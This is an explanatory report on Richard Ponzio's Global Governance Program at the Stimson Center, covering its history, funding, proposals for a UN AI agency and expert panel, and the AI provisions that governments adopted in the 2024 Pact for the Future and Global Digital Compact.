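# Richard Ponzio's Global Governance Program at the Stimson Center and its proposals for UN governance of AI

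## Who is Richard Ponzio, and what does his programme at the Stimson Center do?

Richard Ponzio, a former United Nations official and US State Department adviser, directs the Global Governance, Justice & Security Program at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank founded in 1989. The programme is a small research group that studies global governance, meaning the organisations, treaties and habits of cooperation through which states handle problems that cross their borders. Most of its publications propose changes to those organisations, above all the UN. In 2023 it proposed a UN agency for artificial intelligence, supported by an expert panel, and much of its work since has concerned a set of UN agreements that deal partly with AI.

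Those agreements date from September 2024, when world leaders met at the UN in New York for the Summit of the Future, a meeting about how ageing international institutions could cope with newer risks. Its main product was the Pact for the Future, a text of 56 numbered commitments, called Actions, on subjects from hunger to the make-up of the Security Council. With it the leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, on digital cooperation and AI, and a Declaration on Future Generations. Two of the programme's researchers, Snyder and Yusuf, note in *Turning the Pact for the Future into SDG Action*, an article about the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), that the leaders adopted the Pact by consensus. The Pact is not legally binding, so a good deal depends on whether someone tracks how governments carry out the Actions before the official reviews, which are due by September 2028. The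 programme has made this tracking one of its main jobs.

### Ponzio's career

Ponzio worked on countries coming out of war before he turned to AI. According to his Stimson Center biography, he was a Fulbright fellow at a human development institute in Islamabad from 1997 to 1999, then spent ten years in policy and planning posts for the UN in Afghanistan, Kosovo, Pakistan, Sierra Leone, the Solomon Islands and New York. At the State Department, he started a network of peacebuilding organisations and then coordinated the New Silk Road initiative, a plan under Hillary Clinton and later John Kerry to link Afghanistan's economy with its neighbours'. He holds an Oxford doctorate in politics and international relations, and his first book as sole author, *Democratic Peacebuilding* (2011), is about aid to Afghanistan and other fragile states.

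After leaving government, he ran the Global Governance Program at The Hague Institute for Global Justice, a Dutch research institute. There, in partnership with Stimson, he directed the international commission that led to his current programme.

The selected publications listed in Ponzio's biography stop in June 2019. Their titles are about Afghanistan, peacebuilding and UN reform, and none mentions AI. His expertise is in how international bodies are built and run, and the AI proposals reflect that. The programme modelled its proposed agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency and its proposed panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

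The name to use for Ponzio's programme is the "Global Governance, Justice & Security Program", which is on the Stimson Center's staff list and was still used in September 2026 in *Future of International Cooperation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and Durch, 2026). *Dr. Richard Ponzio*, an undated page from the Global Institute for Strategic Research in Qatar, where he is a senior associate fellow, calls him director of the "Global and Regional Governance Innovation Program". That name looks like a blend of the programme's name and that of the research network it runs.

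### The Albright-Gambari Commission and what followed

Ponzio directed the Commission on Global Security, Justice & Governance, which worked in 2014 and 2015. Its chairs were Madeleine Albright, a former US secretary of state, and Ibrahim Gambari, a former Nigerian foreign minister and senior UN official. William Durch, who had earlier co-directed Stimson's work on peacekeeping, was the research director. The members included José Antonio Ocampo, a former finance minister of Colombia; Jane Holl Lute, a former US deputy secretary of homeland security; and Shyam Saran, a former foreign secretary of India. The commission published its report, *Confronting the Crisis of Global Governance*, in June 2015.

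Those three and a fourth member, Haifa Fahoum Al Kaylani of the Arab International Women's Forum, looked back on it eight years later in their foreword to *Global Governance Innovation Report 2023*, by Ponzio, Yusuf and colleagues (2023). They recalled arguing in 2015 that the world needed a new kind of leadership and new tools, networks and institutions, because they feared growing violence in fragile states, runaway climate change, and economic shocks and cyber-attacks that spread across borders. So the commission was already concerned about digital technology as a source of attacks, but AI was not among the fears they listed.

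The commission's central idea was "just security". According to the foreword, its purpose was to stop international policy debates from neglecting either justice or security. Ponzio and colleagues still use the phrase in 2026 to mean a world that is both more secure and more just. It works better as a reminder than as a rule for decisions, because it does not settle which of the two should give way when they conflict. An international AI body would soon face this problem, since tight control over dangerous systems, which serves security, can conflict with giving poorer countries a fair share of the technology, which is a matter of justice.

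The four members were more definite about institutions, calling in 2023 for fundamental reform of three UN bodies: the Security Council, which can authorise sanctions and force; the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote; and the Peacebuilding Commission, which advises on countries emerging from conflict. All three remain on the programme's agenda and have their own Actions in the Pact.

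According to the Stimson Center's *Strengthening Global Governance*, the center ran a follow-on programme, Just Security 2020, from 2016 to 2020. WISH's *Dr. Richard Ponzio*, a conference biography from Qatar, lists him as its director. 2020 was the UN's 75th anniversary (UN75), which reformers hoped to use as an occasion for change. A publication list from the Global Governance Innovation Network (2025) includes work the team published each June before and after the anniversary: *An Innovation Agenda for UN75* (2019), *UN 2.0* (2020), *Beyond UN75* (2021) and *Road to 2023* (2022). *Road to 2023* had "Pact for the Future" in its subtitle more than two years before governments adopted a text of that name.

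In 2018, Ponzio and Durch edited a book on just security with Joris Larik, a scholar at Leiden University. Durch still edits the programme's reports, and Larik is still a senior adviser.

### The network

The Global Governance Innovation Network (GGIN) grew out of the UN75 Global Governance Forum, an anniversary event held on 16–18 September 2020, according to GGIN's *Pact Innovation Forum* (2026). It aims to bring academic research to international policymakers. By 2023 it had four lead institutions: Stimson; the Academic Council on the United Nations System (ACUNS), an association of scholars who study the UN; Plataforma CIPÓ, a think tank in Rio de Janeiro; and Leiden University. Three more had joined by June 2024: the Savannah Centre in Abuja, the Council on Energy, Environment and Water in India, and the Global Institute for Strategic Research in Qatar.

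According to ACUNS's page *The Global Governance Innovation Network*, the network has ninety-five partner institutions from around the world. Every partner is also an institutional member of ACUNS, so the figure measures the reach of the network's mailing list and meetings, and is a poor guide to how many organisations do research for it. The page lists four areas of work: economic and social governance, peace and security, human rights and the rule of law, and the environment. Technology has no area of its own, so AI comes up within the others.

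### How a small staff produces so much

The Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Network* page lists Ponzio, nonresident fellow Larik and research associate Rebecca Snyder as the project team. They could not produce two long reports a year, along with policy briefs, podcasts and commentaries, on their own, and universities supply much of the extra labour.

*Global Governance Innovation Report 2024* (Ponzio, Yusuf and Larik, 2024) credits fourteen graduate students: nine from Leiden, three from the New School in New York and two from Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar. Snyder was one of the New School students. Two years later she coordinated the network and was the report's second author, according to the front matter of *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026). Eight students worked on the 2026 edition. Peter Hoffman and Mark Johnson,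 the New School professors who supervised most of them, were also co-authors, and they lead the evaluation work on the Pact Monitoring Toolkit, the programme's indicators for grading progress on the Pact. Using students lets the programme cover many topics at low cost and gives them good training, but it also means that people near the start of their careers do a large part of the research.

Online consultation is one of the two main ways the programme tests its ideas on outsiders. The Global Governance Innovation Network's *G20 and Global Governance Innovation E-Consultation Synthesis Report* (2026) came out of six weeks of written discussion between February and April 2026. Each segment of the discussion had a new theme, such as collective security and justice. The report was intended for the G20, the group of large economies that the United States chairs in 2026. Ponzio co-directs T20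 U.S., the think-tank group that feeds ideas into the G20 under that presidency.

The other way is to meet diplomats, often in what the network calls "Track 1.5" dialogues, where officials and outside experts talk informally. Ponzio and colleagues list these meetings in the 2026 report. In July 2025 the missions of sixteen countries and the European Union co-sponsored a roundtable for ambassadors on following up the Pact. In March 2026 nine missions, including those of Germany, Namibia, India, Brazil and the United Kingdom, co-hosted a lunch on the same subject. The mix of rich and poorer countries is a strength. But the United States, China and Russia appear on neither list of sponsors, and most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. The programme's contacts are best among governments that already like the UN. Those contacts help with drafting, but they help much less with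 persuading the states whose consent a strong AI agency would need.

### Who pays

The 2026 GGIR received funding from the State of Qatar and two foundations, the American Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, which focuses on catastrophic risks. Ponzio and colleagues thank all three but do not say how much each gave. The network has also held retreats on the Pact at the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's Pocantico Center near New York.

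Earlier editions of the report had other backers. In 2023, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German foundation, and the governments of Qatar and Switzerland supported a wider project made up of the report, an index of how countries contribute to global governance and an opinion survey in twelve large countries. The 2024 edition credits only Qatar with financing its production.

Qatar's role goes beyond the grants. The Doha Forum, a yearly diplomatic conference, has co-published a report with Stimson every year since 2019. The Peninsula's *Doha Forum and partners launch Future of International Cooperation Report 2025* (2025) describes the forum as Qatar's flagship platform. The Global Institute for Strategic Research has been a co-publisher since 2023. It belongs to Hamad Bin Khalifa University, which is part of the Qatar Foundation and also supplies student researchers. Ponzio holds a fellowship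 at the institute, and Mohamed Ali Chihi, who helped supervise its research for the 2026 report, holds one at Stimson.

The connection extends to AI. In March 2024 Ponzio argued for new international institutions for AI and peacebuilding in an article on the opinion site Project Syndicate. The site's *Richard Ponzio* page lists Mubarak Al-Kuwari of the Doha Forum as a co-author. None of this is evidence that Qatar dictated a recommendation, and the programme discloses the relationship in its reports. But Qatar is a funder, a publishing partner and a source of researchers, so the Qatari partners' support for a proposal may not be independent.

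### Two yearly reports

The programme produces two annual reports. Stimson publishes the GGIR alone each June and the Future of International Cooperation Report (FIC) each September with the Doha Forum and the Qatari institute.

| Year | GGIR (June) | FIC (September) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Peace, security and humanitarian action | Governance for global and regional problem-solving |
| 2024 | The global economy and human security | Technology governance, development and security |
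| 2025 | The Pact and environmental governance | Justice |
| 2026 | The Pact and a new peace and security architecture | Trust |

The FIC reports have two numberings, which can mislead. The Peninsula calls the 2025 report the seventh in the series, counting from the start of the Doha Forum partnership in 2019. Ponzio and colleagues call the 2026 report the fourth, counting from 2023, when the series took its present title. The forum can also take its theme from the report. Gulf Times' *Doha Forum set to explore rebuilding global trust amid growing challenges* (2026) gives "Redefining Global Trust", the subtitle of FIC 2026, as the theme of the forum due to open on 5 December.

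The programme set out its proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency (IA2) in FIC 2023, not in that year's GGIR. The 2023 GGIR is about preventing and ending wars. It names "unconstrained artificial intelligence" among the world's growing problems, and its chapter on disarmament includes new technology.

The 2024 GGIR is about reforming the institutions that manage the world economy, so that more money reaches poor countries and climate projects. It deals with AI in its chapter on trade, where a box proposes widening the IA2's mandate to cover economic governance, though no government had yet agreed to create the agency.

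After the summit, the programme shifted its emphasis from proposing new institutions to following up on those governments had accepted. The Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2025* (2025) pairs a first check on the Pact with proposals on climate change, pollution and the loss of species. It also notes progress towards two new UN bodies on AI, a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue. The *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (2026) combines a second check on the Pact with ideas for UN mediation, peacekeeping and Security Council reform. Its online summary proposes ten "flagship commitments" that governments could point to by 2028, and includes the AI panel and dialogue under a single item on science, technology and human rights.

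The programme publishes its more specialised work on AI in shorter papers. In March 2025, Nudhara Yusuf and two co-authors wrote a brief connecting the Declaration on Future Generations with the Global Digital Compact. In *Negotiation Process-Design*, Johnson, Larik and Ponzio (2026) discussed how negotiators should organise talks on AI governance, with attention to the United States. In May 2026, Naomi Kilungu and Sandra Poni Tombe examined what African countries need from AI governance and the disproportionate risks they face.

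## Which AI institutions has the programme proposed, and could they work?

Ponzio, Nudhara Yusuf, Freddie Mallinson and Mohammed Shahrukh set out the plan for a UN AI agency and its expert panel in the Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2023*, along with two smaller ideas, one about autonomous weapons and one about the UN's development goals. The panel was workable, and governments have since created something like it. It is less clear that the agency could work. Most of its work would be advocacy, advice and coordination, which a small office could do. The part that resembles nuclear inspection would need powers the UN does not have.

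### The 2023 design

The four authors began by asking who makes the rules. Large technology companies had more knowledge and money than the governments trying to regulate them, so the companies were setting the agenda and, in the authors' view, racing to the bottom on safety. The United States relied on voluntary guidelines while the European Union and China were writing binding rules, and most poorer countries had little part in the debate.

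To find common ground, they compared eleven existing sets of AI principles, including those of UNESCO and the Japanese government, and settled on three of their own:

- **Safety** covers engineering faults, such as a chatbot that gives biased answers, and security risks. The security risks run from misuse by attackers to failures of autonomous systems that could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. The authors think existing tools such as legal liability and licensing can deal with many of the engineering faults.
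- **Sustainability** mostly means that the rules themselves should last. Rules written for one moment soon go out of date, so regulators must be able to adapt them. The agreement must also survive if the United States or China tries to act alone or looks for a friendlier forum.
- **Inclusion** means that all countries should have a say and a share of the benefits. By default, the authors argue, the rewards of AI go to a few while everyone bears the risks.

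These aims are sensible, but sustainability can conflict with inclusion, because rules that change quickly are hard to negotiate among 193 governments.

A global framework built on these principles would get governments to agree on core principles, set up safeguards with monitoring and audits, and help countries use AI for development. Human rights would be part of all three functions. The proposal also called for a ban or suspension of AI that breaks international human rights law until its operators put adequate safeguards in place.

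The proposed agency, the IA2, would support the framework. In June 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had suggested a UN office for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Ponzio and his co-authors wanted a full agency because they thought a small office might lack the agility, capacity and authority to coordinate others.

### The agency's five tasks

1. **Advocacy and fundraising.** The IA2 would make global efforts to regulate AI more visible and find money for them. This takes a good director and a press office, but no new legal powers.
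2. **Advice.** It would offer "thought leadership" on AI agreements in the General Assembly and the Security Council. The expert panel would do much the same job.
3. **Monitoring companies.** It would check and report on the AI industry's safeguards, to see whether they comply with an international regulatory framework.
4. **Development.** It would help states and regional bodies coordinate their use of AI for development. Several UN bodies already work on this, so the agency would add little unless they accepted its lead.
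5. **Sharing lessons.** It would connect the many existing initiatives on AI governance and pass on what works. This is cheap and useful, and participants need only agree to exchange information.

Only the monitoring of companies resembles what IAEA inspectors do. As the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, the inspectors visit civilian nuclear sites, verify that nobody is diverting material to weapons, and report to the Security Council and the General Assembly.

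The development task resembles the IAEA's other job, which is to help countries use nuclear energy peacefully. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries get access to civilian nuclear technology on condition that they accept IAEA safeguards. The IA2's list of tasks includes both help and monitoring but doesn't make help conditional on monitoring, so a government that wanted help would have no extra reason to let inspectors in.

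The IA2 would also be weaker than the body that OpenAI's founders proposed in May 2023. That body could inspect and audit any company or government whose AI passed a certain level of capability, enforce safety standards and restrict the release of dangerous systems. None of the IA2's five tasks includes a power to stop anything, although the people who proposed it wanted bans on AI that violates human rights.

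### What monitoring would require

Inspectors need rules to check companies against. The 2023 proposal refers to an "emerging international regulatory framework", but governments had not agreed on one. They would have to decide which AI systems it covers, which safeguards developers must have, and what happens to a company that refuses an inspection. They would then have to write these rules into national law, because a UN body has no direct authority over a company in California or Hangzhou.

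The International Civil Aviation Organization is a gentler model. It audits how states carry out aviation standards, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but does not audit the industry. An IA2 modelled on it would check national AI regulators. Governments might accept that more readily, but the checks would achieve little in a country with a weak regulator or none.

If the agency did inspect companies, its staff would need to test models before release and see training records, test results and security arrangements, which companies guard as trade secrets. Ponzio and his co-authors want companies to report their risks, safety protocols and guardrails openly, which would help but would not replace inspection. They also point to the "black-box problem", which is that people do not fully understand how an AI system gets from its data to its decisions. While a nuclear inspector can measure how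 enriched a sample of uranium is, an AI inspector with complete access to a model could find some dangerous abilities by testing it but could not be sure of having found them all.

The IA2 would be expensive, because it would have to hire people whom AI companies also want and buy computing power for its tests. The report proposing the agency gives no budget, staff numbers or funding formula. If the IA2 relied on voluntary donations, a country that disliked its findings could stop paying. Compulsory contributions from UN members would protect it better. The report recommends them for the UN's Peacebuilding Fund but does not mention them in its plan for the IA2.

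### Can inspectors find AI?

The paper acknowledges a more basic difficulty. The IAEA deals with materials that give off radiation, in buildings where it can install sensors and cameras, and it usually knows if someone blocks its view. The IA2 would have to regulate a technology "without a clear physical marker", and would find it much harder to detect AI development outside the rules. This difficulty undermines the one task that justifies comparing the IA2 with the IAEA.

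The best option for inspectors would be to track the hardware. Developers train the most powerful models on large numbers of specialised chips, in data centres whose size and electricity use make them hard to hide. Few countries make the chips. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2024 that the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan designed and produced over 90 per cent of them. Manufacturers could record each advanced chip and its buyer, owners could report resales, and inspectors could compare the records with the chips they found in data centres.

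Ponzio and Yusuf moved in this direction a year later. With new co-authors Natika Kantaria and Henrietta Skareng, they added an "AI Chip Registry" to the agency's monitoring task in the Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2024*. In describing the agency, they do not explain how the registry would work, and they repeat the admission about the missing physical marker.

A registry would solve part of the problem by showing who has the capacity to train a powerful model. It would not show what they are training, because the same chips can be used for weather forecasting or weapons design. Once a model is trained, people can copy its files and adapt them with far less hardware than its developers needed to train it. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) gives China's DeepSeek R1 as an example of success in building on open models,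 which anyone can download. Taiwan's status is also a diplomatic problem, because it is central to chip production but is not a member of the UN.

Chips are therefore a fair marker for the training of the largest models but a poor one for everything that happens afterwards. An agency that monitored only the largest training runs could count chips, but one responsible for the safeguards of the whole AI industry would have nothing comparable to count.

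### The expert panel

The programme's other proposed body, the Intergovernmental Cyber and AI Panel (ICAIP), would supply knowledge that governments lack. Its members would be leading scientists, including some who had warned about the dangers of AI, and people from industry, including owners of information infrastructure. They would write comprehensive reports on AI and other new digital technologies, and quickly answer officials' technical questions.

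The panel's model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), is good for building trust but slow. The IPCC has 195 member governments. Its authors write two drafts, outside experts and governments comment on them, and governments then meet to approve the final text. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the IPCC's main assessments appear only every six or seven years, and that an AI report on such a schedule would be out of date by the time it was published. Carnegie recommends continuous assessment, perhaps by several smaller panels, with a system for warning governments about new dangers. Ponzio and colleagues made the same point about continuous assessment in 2024, in almost the same words.

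Industry members would be harder to handle than slow drafting. Companies develop most advanced AI, so a panel without their staff would miss much of what they know. But those members would help write the evidence that governments use to regulate their companies, and the 2023 proposal has no rule on conflicts of interest. It also does not specify whether governments would approve the panel's reports, as they do at the IPCC. Governments can settle these design problems by negotiation, and a panel does not need the right to enter data centres. The UN now has its own Scientific Panel on AI, but the proposed agency has not been created.

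### Software to keep weapons within the law

In 2023 the programme proposed a new treaty requiring every autonomous weapon to contain a "digital advocate", software that would hold the weapon to international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit suffering in war. The software was meant to be an equivalent of soldiers' training in the laws of war. While a human operator was in contact with the weapon, the advocate would warn the operator about any order likely to break the law. If the weapon lost contact while continuing its mission, the advocate would force it to act lawfully. Governments could also show each other the advocate's code while keeping the rest of the weapon's code secret, which might build some trust.

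It is an attractive idea, but I would not expect it to work as described. <br>

The law requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Both judgements depend on the particular place and moment, which makes them hard to turn into code that engineers can test. The advocate would also rely on the weapon's own sensors, so if they misidentified an ambulance as a military truck, the advocate would make the same error.

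In 2024 the Stimson team reprinted a diagram by Bruun, Bo and Goussac which shows that an autonomous weapon's compliance with the law depends partly on factors outside its software. These include how well its user understands it, how predictable its surroundings are, whether an enemy is interfering, and how long it operates.

Sharing the code would not prove much either, because a government could not tell from the published version whether the weapon ran the same code or whether other software could override it. To find out, it would need access to the weapon itself. Publication might also help an enemy fool the advocate, for example by making military vehicles look civilian.

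The same authors also proposed a simpler measure, a ban on nuclear weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The ban would be hard to verify, but it is easy to state and does not require software to make legal judgements. In their 2024 section on a weapons treaty, Ponzio and colleagues called for meaningful human control over the use of force and did not mention the digital advocate.

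### The Compact as a development goal

The second companion idea was to use the Global Digital Compact, which governments had yet to negotiate in 2023, to connect the many technology targets scattered across the UN's seventeen Sustainable Development Goals. The authors found at least one such target in fourteen of the goals. They also wanted the Compact to fill gaps left when governments set the goals in 2015, such as the beneficial use of AI. They called the result an "integrated SDG", meaning a goal that cuts across the existing seventeen without becoming an eighteenth.

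The Compact would have its own targets and indicators, mostly borrowed from the existing goals. Governments would include them in national plans and in the voluntary progress reports they already give the UN. This would be cheap and would need no new organisation. But better reporting would not fund internet connections or computing power, and by the paper's figures only 15 per cent of the goals' targets were on track in 2023. The Compact would also do little about dangerous AI, since it is mainly about access.

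### How the design changed

Over the next eighteen months, the proposed agency's role was narrowed and then expanded, and one paper left the agency out. Ponzio's March 2024 article on Project Syndicate had a third author, Sultan Barakat, then director of the Global Institute for Strategic Research. The version that Diplomatic Courier republished omitted the IA2's development task and did not name the IAEA. The three also wanted the agency's design to reflect the advice of the UN's advisory body on AI. That body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed an AI office and left an agency as a question for reflection.

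In September 2024, Ponzio, Yusuf, Kantaria and Skareng proposed a larger version of the agency. Besides the chip registry, its work would cover access to AI, disinformation, and initiatives at the World Trade Organization and the G20. They replaced the ICAIP with the scientific panel that was by then in drafts of the Compact, and proposed putting that panel under the IA2.

The report also proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it, mainly to benefit poorer countries. It was modelled on Gavi, which helps poorer countries get vaccines, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The panel would handle science, the IA2 would handle policy and monitoring, and the Collaborative would share knowledge and resources. Adding the Collaborative gives poorer countries a better reason to join,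 but it also creates a conflict of interest, because the IA2 would monitor AI companies while supporting a partnership that depends on their products.

In an interview on 2 October 2024, published by Correio Sabiá as *AI raises concerns for its potential to change the 'nature of warfare'*, Ponzio again compared the IA2 to the IAEA. But he accepted that there was no global consensus on how to regulate AI and that some people feared a strong international body would stifle innovation. He also said that nobody could prevent certain countries and companies from developing the technology, and that the aim should be to manage it better. That aim is reasonable, but it is quite different from the IAEA's work against the spread of nuclear weapons.

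The programme's March 2025 brief, *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* (Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, 2025), proposed a Global AI Foresight Network to complement the UN's scientific panel. Governments, businesses and researchers would meet regularly to discuss where AI might be heading. They would imagine several possible futures, watch for early signs of trouble, and work backwards from a future they wanted to the policies that might produce it. Ponzio was the project lead but did not co-write the brief.

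The brief's three-part diagram is much like the one from 2024, but it replaces the IA2 with an unnamed "agile regulatory system". A foresight network is far easier to create than an inspectorate, but governments can also ignore it far more easily.

### Alternatives to a single agency

An agency like the IAEA had prominent supporters in 2023, including Guterres, OpenAI's founders and, according to IPS, the Elders, a group of former leaders. Several policy researchers preferred other arrangements.

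Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that the UN should work through its existing agencies. Nuclear technology depends on scarce materials and secret knowledge, he writes, while data, algorithms and expertise in AI are easier to get, and private companies lead the field. Governments broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous but disagree about the long-term risks of AI. They struggle to agree even on narrow questions. In 2023, five countries, including India and Russia, voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, and eight abstained, including China and Israel. Nabil proposes that expert groups identify problems in particular fields, such as arms control or human rights, and that existing UN bodies deal with them.

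This would work well for problems that belong to one field. It would work less well for a general-purpose model, which people can use in medicine, finance and war, because no existing agency is responsible for examining the model itself. Governments can also check whether a company uses the safeguards it has promised without first agreeing about human extinction. Nabil mainly criticises the idea of a broad agency with no specific mandate, and he accepts that the UN may eventually need new bodies. His criticism applies more to the five-task IA2 than to a small agency that did only inspections.

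The Carnegie Endowment expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in overall charge. Some would include every country and others only a few, and many could start work without a treaty. This is probably the most realistic forecast of the three, given the rivalry between the United States and China. The Carnegie Endowment concedes that it would have gaps and duplication, and that governments would pick whichever forum suited them best. Ponzio's best reply is that many countries get left out. In his October 2024 interview, he cited the UN advisory body's finding that 118 countries took part in none of seven leading international AI forums. A UN agency could give those countries a seat and still be one institution among several.

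Kerry and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, go further and see the lack of a centre as an advantage. They call attempts to consolidate AI governance premature, and compare good AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. They argue that with many groups working in parallel, some will succeed where others fail, and all can adapt as the technology changes.

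The comparison suits research and the exchange of ideas, where duplication does little harm. It suits safety checks less well, because inspecting most developers carefully does not make up for one that escapes oversight. The internet also has a body, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, that manages domain names for the whole network, because conflicting sets of addresses would cause chaos. An AI agency makes most sense if it similarly has one narrow job that fails when developers can opt out, such as checking the largest training runs.

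## How did the programme campaign for the Summit of the Future, and what did governments adopt?

The programme campaigned for an ambitious summit from June 2022 to September 2024, and in the final year it also called for an AI agency and an expert panel. Governments agreed to set up a panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but not an agency. The panel is the programme's best claim to success, though more influential people were also calling for one.

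### From *Road to 2023* to the Global Futures Forum

Guterres proposed the summit in September 2021 in *Our Common Agenda*, his report on reviving international cooperation, and the programme set out to fill in the details. In *Road to 2023*, Ponzio, Yusuf and colleagues (2022) made twenty main recommendations. They expected the summit in 2023, but governments later moved it to 2024.

The report also suggested steps for getting there, including building consensus around a few reforms, adopting a "Pact for the Future" and arranging for someone to follow it up, according to *Stimson Report Provides Recommendations for 2023 Summit of the Future*, a summary by the sustainable development institute IISD. That June, ACUNS gave the report its own panel at its annual meeting in Geneva (ACUNS, *Road to 2023*, 2022).

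In September 2022 the team expanded on three of the twenty recommendations in the Stimson Center's *Rethinking Global Cooperation* (2022): the Global Digital Compact, the Declaration on Future Generations and a New Agenda for Peace. The team acknowledged that all three built on ideas from *Our Common Agenda*. It also gave *Rethinking Global Cooperation* to the UN as a contribution to the Compact. The plan for an AI agency came a year later.

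Nudhara Yusuf, who coordinated the research network, also worked for the Coalition for the UN We Need, an alliance of civil society organisations. The coalition held a Global Futures Forum in New York in March 2023, which Yusuf coordinated, so that these organisations could agree on what to ask of the summit. According to ACUNS (2023), the research network jointly led the forum.

The forum had seven themes. The International Environment Forum lists the digital compact among them, alongside subjects such as finance, human rights and peace, but AI did not have its own theme. More than 180 people attended in person each day, according to the Coalition for the UN We Need, and the organisers spent another day meeting UN missions. The forum produced an "Interim People's Pact", a list of civil society proposals that Yusuf called an evolving document.

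### Promoting the AI proposals

The programme published its plans for the agency and the panel in September 2023. More than a third of the leaders who spoke in that month's General Assembly debate raised the risks of AI, according to Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #129* (2023).

The campaign's first big public event was at the Paris Peace Forum, a conference on international cooperation, on 11 November. *Prospects for Global Governance to Harness AI for Humanity*, by Ponzio, Yusuf and Al Baker, lists the participants. Ponzio and Fatema Al-Baker of the Doha Forum moderated. The speakers included Maria Fernanda Espinosa, a former president of the General Assembly, and Chris Sharrock, Microsoft's vice president for UN affairs. Yusuf spoke as lead author of the report's chapter on AI, which suggests that she contributed at least as much as Ponzio to the agency's design.

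An expert roundtable on governing AI followed at the Doha Forum on 10 December. The Stimson Center later thanked participants in both meetings for contributing to its 2024 report, so the meetings helped with research as well as publicity. Both also had a friendly host in the Doha Forum, which had co-published the proposals and co-hosted the Paris session.

The best record of the programme's requests to governments is a five-page Stimson Center paper that Ponzio submitted to the UN for the "zero draft", the first version of the Pact. It is undated, but he wrote it after Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023. Ponzio asked for the IA2 and for an expert panel that would build on the advisory body's work. These requests took up about half a page, and the rest covered a dozen or so other reforms, including a summit of the UN and the G20 every two years and a stronger Peacebuilding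 Commission. He did not mention the programme's other two AI proposals from 2023, which concerned autonomous weapons and using the Compact as a development goal.

Ponzio continued to argue for the agency in the press. In a March 2024 article, *A breakthrough opportunity for global governance*, he, Al Kuwari and Barakat expected resistance from governments and others. But they saw signs of political momentum in the G20's New Delhi declaration and in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had adopted at a British summit on AI safety. Both were statements of intent, so they were much better evidence that governments could agree on a text than that they would pay for an inspectorate.

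### The Nairobi conference

The campaign's largest event was the UN Civil Society Conference in Nairobi on 9 and 10 May 2024. Yusuf co-chaired it with Carole Osero-Ageng'o of HelpAge International and Maher Nasser of the UN, and Ponzio helped with the fundraising. The conference's *ImPact for the Future Outcome Package* (2024) records 2,158 civil society representatives and 317 officials, from 115 countries. Seventy per cent of participants came from Africa. The organisers put the conference together in nine weeks.

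Its main invention was the "ImPact Coalition", a group of organisations that would help governments willing to champion a particular reform. Each coalition needed at least five civil society organisations, three of them from the global South, and a work plan that ran at least until the summit. Twenty coalitions reported back at the end of the conference.

One of the coalitions dealt with AI and "cybertech". The United Nations Civil Society Conference's *Draft Programme* (2024) lists Ponzio as the coalition's only contact. Its principles of safety, sustainability and inclusion came from Stimson's programme, which had based the IA2 on the same three. The coalition had become less of a Stimson project by the time the organisers published the conference's results, when Ponzio shared the contact role with the UN University's Centre for Policy Research and Linda Bonyo of the Lawyers Hub, an African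 organisation.

The conference gave campaigners access to the diplomats in charge of the drafts. Germany and Namibia led the talks on the Pact, and Sweden and Zambia led those on the Compact. All four countries took part in a public session with civil society, which the organisers hoped would influence the next draft of the Pact. That draft came out a week later, which left little time for major changes.

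Lawyers Hub and Stimson moderated another session of the AI coalition in New York, during the public events just before the summit. The session was about *Governing AI for Humanity*, a new report by the UN's advisory body, according to John Cabot University's *Director Francesco Lapenta Speaks at Historic UN "Summit of the Future"*.

### What governments agreed on AI

The General Assembly adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote on 22 September 2024 (UN General Assembly, *The Pact for the Future*, 2024). It did so without a last-minute amendment proposed by Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and others (UN News, *Pact for the Future*, 2024). The amendment would have ruled out intervention in matters of national sovereignty and given priority to talks between governments, at the expense of groups like the programme.

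Most of the language on AI is in the Compact's fifth objective, which takes up about two pages of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations*. Governments committed to two new institutions:

- An Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will assess the technology's impacts, risks and opportunities. Its members must come from a balanced range of regions.
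- A Global Dialogue on AI Governance will bring together governments and "all relevant stakeholders". It will take place in the margins of existing UN meetings.

The Compact does not settle how large the panel will be, who chooses its members or who pays for it. Governments left these questions to later negotiations, led by one developed and one developing country.

Much of the rest is voluntary. Governments promised to "promote" transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI, and called on standards bodies to work together. They asked the Secretary-General for ideas on voluntary funding to help poorer countries build AI skills and computing power. Companies can endorse the Compact, and the UN will publish the names of those that do. The fifth objective does not require developers to report dangers, allow others to test their models or delay releases.

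The Pact itself deals with military AI in Action 27. Governments agreed to "advance with urgency" their talks on lethal autonomous weapons in an existing group of government experts, with the aim of developing "an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording leaves room for either a treaty or the political declaration that opponents of a treaty prefer. Governments also affirmed that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, but they set no deadline for the talks.

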